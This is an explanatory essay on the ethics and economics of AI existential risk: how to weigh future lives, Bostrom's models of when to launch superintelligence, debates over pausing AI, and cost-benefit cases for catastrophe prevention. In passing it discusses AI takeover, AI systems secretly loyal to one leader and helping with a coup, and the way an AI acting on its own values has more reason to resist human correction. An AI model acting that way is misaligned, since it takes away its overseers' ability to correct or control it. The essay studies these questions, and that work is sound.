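Older research suggests that people care less about lives saved later. In surveys of 3,000 American households published in 1994 by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney, the median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. If the weight of a life stayed at 1 in 45 beyond 100 years, the example programme would still gain the equivalent of 22 million lives today, about 90 times what the nets save. If the weight kept falling at the same average rate, lives more than a century away would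 add only about 600. Respondents may have thought that later generations would find other ways to save those people. Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and that with some wordings people hardly discount future lives.

Opinions about superintelligence itself are clearer. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its choice of questions may have influenced the result. The poll also covered only Americans, though a superintelligence would affect people in many other countries.

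## Deciding when to build advanced AI

So far, the example programme has cost only money. But rules that make AI safer may also delay it, and people whom AI might have saved will die during the delay. The longest delay worth accepting for a given cut in risk depends on whose lives one counts. For the example programme alone, the answers range from hours to thousands of years.

### Lives lost per second

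Bostrom based his 2003 figures on the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, which holds about 10^13 stars. He assumed that a civilisation could draw 10^42 computer operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 human lives a century, so each second of delay in settling it would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If only biological people lived there, 10 billion to a star, each second of delay would still lose over 10^13 potential lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

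Bostrom also calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, even though those figures make speed look like the only thing that matters. Both claims hold because the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk are fractions of the same huge total. If the resources of space last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of whatever they can support. One percentage point of extra survival gains a hundredth, as much as 10 million years of delay would lose. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach makes the required reduction five times smaller.

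Bostrom added that the calculation changes for someone who counts only existing people, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. He returned to that case 23 years later.

### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within roughly a century if medicine doesn't change.

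His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, that chance would have to be below 33%.

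In the next model, people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)**

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. The table gives some of the resulting delays.

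| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

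The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and needn't take long if it is very fast.

The constant death rate of 1 in 40 is a more doubtful input than the 1,400 years. It implies that 2.5% of people, or about 208 million, die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%, or 62 million, because most people are young and won't die for decades. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but the constant rate makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the real death rate in the same formula, the 8-month delay in the table becomes about 11 years, or slightly less allowing for an aging population.

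The correction also matters if the risk is 10%, the median researcher estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey. With Bostrom's inputs, launching immediately is better unless safety work cuts the risk by about 20% a year. With the real death rate, a cut of about 6% a year is enough to justify waiting.

### How firm the results are

Bostrom then adds other considerations, some of which change the answers a lot. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries that AI would add count for little. If life after AI is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many, the best delay is 4.4 years.

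With a 20% risk that falls by half each year, the corresponding delays are 2.6, 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3 years. So the model's recommended delay is fairly stable when safety research is fast, and much less stable when it is slow.

Even in the cautious version, the best choice carries a lot of risk. If the chance that launching AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and launch when the chance is 21%.

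A further model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and 5% a year for the next five. The first 16 months would take a 20% risk down to about 10%, while the five years after that would only bring it to 8%. The best pause therefore lasts 16 months. If the system was originally five years away, skipping those five years and beginning the pause now would be better still.

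Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his guesses about when safety research is most productive, and he cites no measurements for them. It also requires developers to stop just when a finished system is most valuable to them. Bostrom says tests at this stage are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### The old, the ill and the poor

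The average hides large differences between people. If safety work lowers AI risk by 10% a year, the launch formula implies that someone with a 5% chance of dying within a year should accept an AI risk of up to 32%, while someone with a 0.2% chance should wait until the risk is about 1%.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, he thinks it should launch sooner than would be best for the average person. People in poor countries are younger on average, which favors waiting, but he finds that their shorter life expectancy outweighs this.

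He considers the objection that people over about 70 have already had a full life, so the young should take priority. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that the young also love people who have little time left to live.

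The argument about the poor holds only if they receive the treatments. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that in the model everyone lives longer, whereas companies or governments might keep the best medicine for a few. A poor person would then face the full risk of extinction while gaining little of the 1,400 years of life.

### Objections to counting only existing people

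In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. He also expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration, despite Bostrom's statement that the paper doesn't support any particular policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality.

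Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or as one party in a "moral parliament" where different theories bargain, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to how governments make decisions than the impersonal view in his earlier papers is. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but denied that they are indifferent to extinction.

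Habryka has the stronger argument, and a calculation by another commenter shows that even a weak concern for future generations would justify a considerably longer delay. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves should wait 8 months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of all future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 more years.

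The commenter who made this calculation also imagined killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this has the same value as a 97% risk of killing everyone, although almost anyone would consider the killing monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress.

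Critics also pointed out that the worst outcome in the model is death, whereas AI might instead help a few people dominate everyone else forever, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models this last possibility and agrees that it would justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the whole approach and calls the acceleration it supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

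### What a year's delay costs

We can compare the two views by asking how much a year of delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the population each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many existing people as would die because of it.

This figure is only a starting point. No technology would stop every death on the day of its launch, since treatments take time to test and distribute. AI also saves nobody if it goes wrong, so if the risk of that is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is closer to 0.6%. Counting deaths also ignores how many years each person loses. If AI cured diseases but didn't slow ageing, most of the people who died during a delay would lose relatively few years, whereas extinction would also kill every child.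 On the other hand, the figure leaves out suffering that AI might relieve and the chance of a war or pandemic during the delay. It also leaves out people not yet born.

The danger from other catastrophes matters especially to people who give weight to future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) describes a civilisation that faces a steady background risk until superintelligence removes it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger proportion each year than the background risk reduces the chance of surviving. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques with them might encourage them to launch sooner and wouldn't always reduce the total risk.

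Ord's estimates imply a risk of 6 or 7% a century from everything except AI, or about 0.07% a year. If aligned AI would end that danger, humanity loses 0.07% of its future each year without it, which is hundreds of thousands of times more than the loss of a few galaxies. The table compares the different losses. The last column applies the launch formula to a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year.

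| What delay costs | Share lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point less risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 5 months | 8 months |
| Existing lives, at the real death rate | 0.75% | 16 months | 11 years |
| Humanity's future, through other catastrophes | 0.07% | 15 years | 33 years |
| Time in a million-year future on Earth | 1 in a million | 10,000 years | 95 years |
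| Time in a billion-year future in space | 1 in a billion | 10 million years | 160 years |

A percentage point of safety could therefore be worth a delay of at most 10 million years, but it would not be sensible to wait that long. Even on the purely cosmic view, the best delay in the table is only 160 years, because by then the AI risk is so small that waiting longer would gain almost nothing. Moving from a million years on Earth to a billion in space adds just 65 years to the best delay. The table assumes that safety research keeps making progress at the same rate throughout. If progress stopped after 20 years, there would be no reason to wait the other 140.

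The example programme reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000. That reduction is worth 10,000 years of delay if delay only means lost time in space, about five days if delay also prolongs other existential risks, and 12 hours if only existing people count. If the programme's safety rules delayed a successful AI by a week, more than a million existing lives would be lost, compared with the 83,000 that the programme saves. Anyone who judges the programme by its benefits to existing people therefore has to consider whether it slows AI down, as well as its cost in dollars.

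### Growth against the risk of extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones's main result, as Bostrom summarises it, is that the answer is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

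A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose society can stop using the AI whenever it likes, and would then keep its gains and face no further risk. It should continue for as long as

**growth rate > yearly extinction risk × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption)**

Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. The risk is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so society should start using AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, society should stop using AI because the risk offsets the entire gain from growth.

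How long society should keep developing AI depends on how much well-being rises with consumption. If doubling consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, society should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches an upper limit, with the benefit of an extra dollar falling by three quarters each time consumption doubles, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is more realistic.

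Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Longer lives stay valuable to people who already have all the goods they want, so the benefit of living longer doesn't fade as quickly as the benefit of consuming more. The case for taking large risks therefore relies more on better medicine than on greater wealth.

Both models assume that one planner decides for everyone. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points to work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society should adopt a transformative technology gradually, because its harms are uncertain and the companies adopting it don't bear all of them. Ruan adds that we can learn little from models of consumption and survival about what would make life after AGI good, such as health, relationships and control over one's own life.

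### If nobody ever builds it

A delay could also last forever. Some longtermists argue that a future without advanced AI would itself be an existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive on Earth for 100,000 years, never reach another star, and die in a disaster that better technology could have prevented. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future would be almost as great a loss as extinction this century.

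Very few people propose a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The greater concern is that a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to go swimming but keeps deciding that the water is too cold today. Each new generation of leaders, unless they were very old or very ill, would also have their own reasons to wait a few more decades.

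Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but might become permanent. If a future without AI is worth nothing compared with one that has it, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%. If a future without AI is half as good, the limit is 25%. If humanity would stay on Earth even with AI, and would live about as well without it, a permanent pause loses little.

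The danger of a ban becoming permanent seems smaller because the most convincing accounts of permanent regimes rely on AI to enforce the rules, and people enforcing a ban on AI would not have that help. A ban is more likely to become permanent through some other catastrophe that ends civilisation while the ban is in force, and the 0.07% a year already includes that risk.

Faster growth could also help. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which rich societies spend more on safety, so growing quickly through a dangerous period can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the risk at first. But faster growth could worsen those chances if AI companies grow faster than anyone's ability to supervise them.

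### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, the pace of AI development became a public dispute. Calls to slow down included *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Häggström had criticised an earlier paper by Amodei and one by Bostrom for favouring acceleration.

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still support a slowdown. About 0.19% of them would die during a three-month pause, so the pause is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.19 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the pause has to remove only about a fiftieth of it. But if the risk is 0.1%, the cautious estimate used for the example programme, they should accept a delay of only seven weeks, even if it removed the risk entirely. Someone who also counts future generations and expects AI to end other existential risks would accept a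 year and a half to remove the same risk. A dispute about a short pause is therefore likely to depend more on how large the risk from AI is than on how many people could live in the future.

How a pause comes about also matters. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months, and it was unclear who held it. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt its own military and so move the work somewhere more secretive. An international agreement could prevent that if inspectors could check large data centres, but it would be harder to end and might require extensive surveillance.

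His list of ways a pause could backfire covers much of the case against one. A pause that comes too early could use up the public's patience before the dangerous systems exist. Research might move to less careful countries. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Warnings that seem false could discredit the people who gave them, and AI companies might unite to play down the risks.

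One commenter replied that most of these are failures to achieve a pause, and don't show that a successful one would be harmful. A real global pause would also cover hardware and algorithms, and would end once governments agreed that continuing was safe or worth the risk. This is a fair answer to someone who opposes pausing in principle, but it doesn't help a government that can pause only its own companies. That government has to judge how many of the safety gains would remain if the work continued abroad.

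Only one objection on Bostrom's list, the fear of a permanent ban, depends heavily on the far future. The others concern the next few years or decades and would matter just as much to someone who thinks humanity will never leave Earth.

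## Deciding what to work on, and how much

Few people can influence when advanced AI arrives, but many decide how to use their money, career or vote. So far we have used the example programme to compare preventing extinction with buying bednets. Someone who cares about the distant future might instead try to improve how it goes if humanity survives. Even people who care only about those alive today might want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

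### Survival or quality

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

**expected value = chance of survival × quality of the future if humanity survives**

Survival here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover by AIs that create nothing worthwhile counts as not surviving. Quality is a fraction of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. In MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own views, the chance of survival is 80% and quality is 10%, so the expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising quality to 100% instead would bring it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

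The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 361 with a 95% chance of survival and a quality of 5%, but only 1.9 with 65% and 50%. In this model, quality has more room for improvement whenever it is lower than the chance of survival. So the argument relies mostly on the 10% estimate for quality, which is low partly because MacAskill takes seriously the view that value keeps growing with resources. For someone who thinks a happy and lasting society would already achieve 90% of what is possible, with an 80% chance of survival, perfecting survival gains 0.18 and perfecting quality gains 0.08.

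MacAskill adds that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the quality is 10%. But if our work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we were in the badly run world, so the expected quality of the future we saved is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the averages.

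Nobody can perfect either factor, so comparing small changes is a better test. The example programme would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001%, which gains a millionth of the value of the best feasible future. A rival programme could match this by raising quality by 0.000125 percentage points, an eighth of the first programme's effect on survival, but it would still need a way to produce that increase.

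### Which is easier to change

MacAskill guesses that the quality problem is about 100 times larger than the survival problem, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. He thinks neglect and difficulty roughly cancel out, so multiplying his numbers would make quality about 100 times as high a priority as survival. He claims only that the two priorities are at least comparable, evidently because he doesn't trust the product very much. He says that if the case for quality fails, difficulty is probably the reason.

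MacAskill gives several reasons why it might. Most people already want to survive, so campaigners need only convince them that the danger is real, whereas hardly anyone strongly wants distant galaxies to be used well. A single company can pay for alignment research, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment, but rights for AIs or rules for space probably need international agreement. Some of these issues will also become urgent only after AI starts doing most of the research, so work done today may prove irrelevant. New fields take years to grow, so he thinks this one looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

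Hutchinson argues for still putting extinction first because extinction clearly lasts, whereas most other things people do to shape the future fade. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, add that huge numbers of talented people have tried for thousands of years to change values and institutions, often in opposite directions. Any estimate of what one more attempt would achieve is therefore very subjective. If improvements in quality were only a hundredth as likely to last as the prevention of extinction, their advantage of 36 to 1 would become a disadvantage of roughly 1 to 3.

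The difference in persistence is probably not that large. Survival lasts only if later risks stay low. One commenter on Hutchinson's post pointed out that if settling space keeps those risks low, it might also preserve the settlers' ideas and institutions.

MacAskill's best evidence for optimism is the history of AI safety. He and his colleagues were once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and about ten years ago there were almost no organisations working on it to join or donate to. Researchers have since identified tractable problems and started dozens of organisations. This shows that a field can become tractable, but fields that made no progress are easy to forget.

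The two aims often don't conflict. Hutchinson's examples of work that serves both include a pause in AI development and better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. But sometimes people have to choose, as when a researcher could work either on misaligned AI or on preventing people from misusing AI to seize power. Hutchinson thinks misaligned AI is more likely to lead to extinction, because human rulers usually want other humans around.

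Opinion among longtermists seems to have moved towards the second. At a meeting on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants where they would send one very capable person. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth and space governance last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they were probably not representative. For most careers, he thinks personal fit should often decide between the two kinds of work, since an ideal portfolio would include a lot of both.

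### Proposals for a better future

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists possible measures and warns that many may be misguided or even harmful. Several aim to prevent AI from making autocracy easier. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers and officials willing to obey, but AI systems could be loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. Governments could require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, test it for hidden loyalties, and buy military systems from more than one supplier. Companies could limit what even their senior executives can do with the most capable models. Democratic allies of the United States could build more data centres and chip factories to gain bargaining power over whoever leads in AI.

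These measures can conflict with preventing AI takeover. A single project to build superintelligence wouldn't have to race anyone and could stop whenever it found a problem, but it would also put enormous power in a few hands. Forethought considers such plans less attractive once it takes the quality of the future into account. It is also more wary of restricting useful AI to keep misaligned systems from working together. Someone who thinks takeover is by far the largest danger could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion on both.

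A more modest proposal is for major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, for example after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing. If AI could enforce an agreement forever, an expiry date would give later generations a chance to correct mistakes. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

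But expiry dates can end good rules too. If an AI safety treaty came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it would have only a 60% chance of surviving ten votes. Expiry therefore makes most sense where we know least about the right answer. Forethought suggests AI rights and the ownership of space as examples.

Rules for space could matter even if nobody leaves the Solar System. A country or company that captured much of the Sun's energy could outgrow everyone else without a war. Beyond the Solar System, Forethought expects that, by default, whoever arrives first will keep what they find ("seizers keepers"). Governments could adopt a rule that requires international approval for large claims, but only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They could also add a clause to new space laws that permits travel to other stars only for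 science or by international agreement. Few people care about the subject yet, so such a clause might meet little resistance.

Greaves and Tarsney, by contrast, list faster space settlement among the more promising ways to improve the far future. They mention new propulsion technology and bases on the Moon and Mars. The conflict is smaller than it looks if the rules delay settlement by only a few decades, because the affectable universe shrinks so slowly. It would be serious if the rules discouraged settlement altogether.

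AI rights could affect most of the minds that will ever exist, if digital minds are conscious and come to outnumber people. Rights might protect a mind's welfare, let it own itself and earn money, or give it a vote. Forethought argues that welfare and economic rights could also make people safer, because an AI with a decent life and an income has less to gain from a takeover. But giving AIs too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to stay in control, and if AIs had equal votes, their numbers would soon let them decide every election. Forethought has no settled answer and mainly wants people to discuss the question before habits form. It expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so we couldn't infer much from AIs not asking for them.

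Better collective decisions would help with all of these problems. In most elections, voters can name only one candidate. Approval voting lets them support every candidate they find acceptable, and a randomly chosen citizens' assembly gives its members time to study an issue. Countries rarely adopt such reforms, because those in power benefit from the current rules. AI could check facts, forecast the effects of policies and help voters express more detailed preferences. Donors could also fund strategy research by AI systems as soon as the systems are good enough at it. If used badly, the same systems could be very persuasive without being right. Forethought thinks people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. That seems hard to know until someone finds a reliable way to check whether the advice is honest.

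The sharpest conflict with safety is over whether AI should have values of its own. Developers can try to give AI good values, or to make it *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Good values could improve its advice, and they might lead it to treat us well if it ever took over. But an AI that acts on its own view of the good has more reason to resist correction when it disagrees with us. Forethought accepts that this trade-off may be real and important, but still wants developers to pursue both good values and corrigibility.

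### The case for present citizens alone

A government needn't settle any of this to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century, and about 1.85% in the next decade. If these estimates are right, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

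They consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even the mildest catastrophe that meets their definition would kill about five people in nine, so the package would save at least 180,000 Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the test even if only the benefits to those Americans are counted.

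These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is over 20.

The size of the cut in risk is still a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 3% of the decade's risk. That is a modest target, but it applies to the whole package, and most of the money would go to biosecurity. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so meeting it wouldn't show that the AI part is worthwhile. On the same figures, $10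 billion for AI would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 to break even. The example programme is supposed to achieve about two thirds of that cut for a tenth of the money.

The case for the biosecurity spending is firmer because it doesn't depend on unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley say the measures cost less than that.

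The package can pass a US cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. If it prevents 5 million deaths worldwide in expectation, it costs $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 with the more optimistic cut in risk. Bednets save a life for about $4,000. A government that values its citizens' lives at millions of dollars each should buy the package, while a donor who treats all living people equally and ignores future ones should probably buy nets.

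Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to keep to this test in politics and not to push for more behind the scenes. They think following the test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the value of future generations, because the best measures are adopted first and later ones partly address the same risks. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape cut the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. An early-warning system that then halves the chance of an escaped pathogen destroying civilisation cuts the total risk by only another 0.25 percentage points.

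Citizens could also choose to pay to benefit the distant future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to make people more willing to pay by arguing their case openly. That seems the right way to handle the disagreement in a democracy, though very little could be spent on the future if people aren't persuaded.

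### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney call a limited version of the view *minimal longtermism*: philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should move significantly more resources into reducing existential risk from technology, for the sake of the far future. *Expansive longtermism* is the much stronger view that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that the far future is the main consideration in nearly every decision, and that this would remain true even if society spent more than half its income on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the usual arguments support only the minimal version.

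The difference matters for everyday choices. A transport minister choosing between two bus routes can't spend the money on AI safety instead, and the usual arguments give no reason to prefer either route. A defender of the expansive view could reply that a better route slightly raises economic growth, which slightly changes the prospects of civilisation, and that even a tiny change is enormously important if 10^30 lives are at stake. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, since such indirect effects may be too weak to outweigh the immediate ones. It's also often unclear whether the indirect effects are good or bad; more growth might bring dangerous AI sooner, for example.

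They illustrate the question of how much to spend with a simple model. The world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on existential risk. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending achieves the same amount. If an extra dollar currently does m times as much good there as it would in the hands of someone in extreme poverty, the best share of world income to spend is

**m ÷ (m + 4,000)**

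The best share is about 0.25% if m is 10, exactly 50% if m is 4,000 (the example programme's lead over the nets), and 71% if m is 10,000, which would leave about $3,600 a year for each person to live on. If the lead were only 2 to 1, as it roughly is under a constant risk of 20% a century, the best share would be 0.05%, still 50 times what the model assumes the world spends now. People who disagree completely about the far future could therefore agree that the next few billion dollars should be spent.

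Greaves and Tarsney doubt that extreme sacrifice would be the best policy even if it came out best in a calculation. A society that gave up hospitals and the arts to prevent extinction would probably suffer burnout and conflict. After the most direct safety work, the best remaining ways to reduce risk may be good government, education and a healthy economy, which people want anyway.

The table shows where different time horizons lead to different priorities.

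| Choice | If only people alive today count | If the distant future counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting new pathogens early | High priority | High priority |
| AI safety research | High priority if the risk is near the survey medians | High priority if humanity's future is otherwise secure |
| Preventing nuclear war | High priority | Somewhat lower than AI and pandemics |
| Building refuges | Low priority, since they save few people | High priority |
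| Rules for other star systems | Almost no value | Possibly very high |
| Distributing bednets | High priority | Depends on unknown long-run effects |

Nuclear war is lower in the last column because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war over the next century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently ruins humanity's prospects at 0.1%. Forethought gives a reason to narrow this gap. A war that killed billions could destroy today's democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative, which might make the future worse long after the population recovered.

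### The example programme under each assumption

The next table shows the results for the $1 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction through AI by 1 in 100,000. Except where noted, the assumptions are that 10^14 people will live after us, that each counts as much as a person alive today, and that extinction would leave nothing behind.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Compared with the nets' 250,000 |
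|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 83,000 | 0.3 times |
| All future lives count equally | 1 billion | 4,000 times |
| Later lives count 1% less each year | 120,000 | 0.5 times |
| Later lives count 0.1% less each year | 990,000 | 4 times |
| 75% chance of an equally good replacement for humanity | 250 million | 1,000 times |
| AIs certain to build an equally good civilisation | 83,000 | 0.3 times |
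| Later risk stays at 20% a century | 483,000 | 1.9 times |
| Later risk stays at 1% a century | 10 million | 40 times |
| 10% chance that later risk almost vanishes | 100 million | 400 times |

The two discounted rows leave out people born in the next hundred years. Including them would add 63,000 lives at 1% and 95,000 at 0.1%, which doesn't change either ranking. The 75% row is probably too pessimistic for a future confined to Earth.

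The nets come out ahead in three rows. To choose them, the government would have to ignore future people, discount their lives at well above 0.1% a year, or be confident that AIs would replace us with something just as good. The last column also shows how much less effective the programme could be before the nets came out ahead. With all future lives counted equally, it could be 4,000 times less effective than assumed. If later risk stays at 20% a century, the nets win if the programme is only half as effective as assumed. Moderate doubts can also add up. With a 20% risk per century and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the programme saves about 330,000 lives, only a third more than the nets.

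Errors in the other direction matter as much. If the risk of extinction through AI is 1% and the programme still removes a hundredth of it, every figure for the programme becomes ten times larger, and the programme beats the nets in all nine rows. So a government that can't agree about ethics might learn more from studying what safety spending achieves. The table also assumes that the programme never backfires or delays useful AI. Either effect could reverse the result in any row where the programme leads.

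### What a major funder does

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

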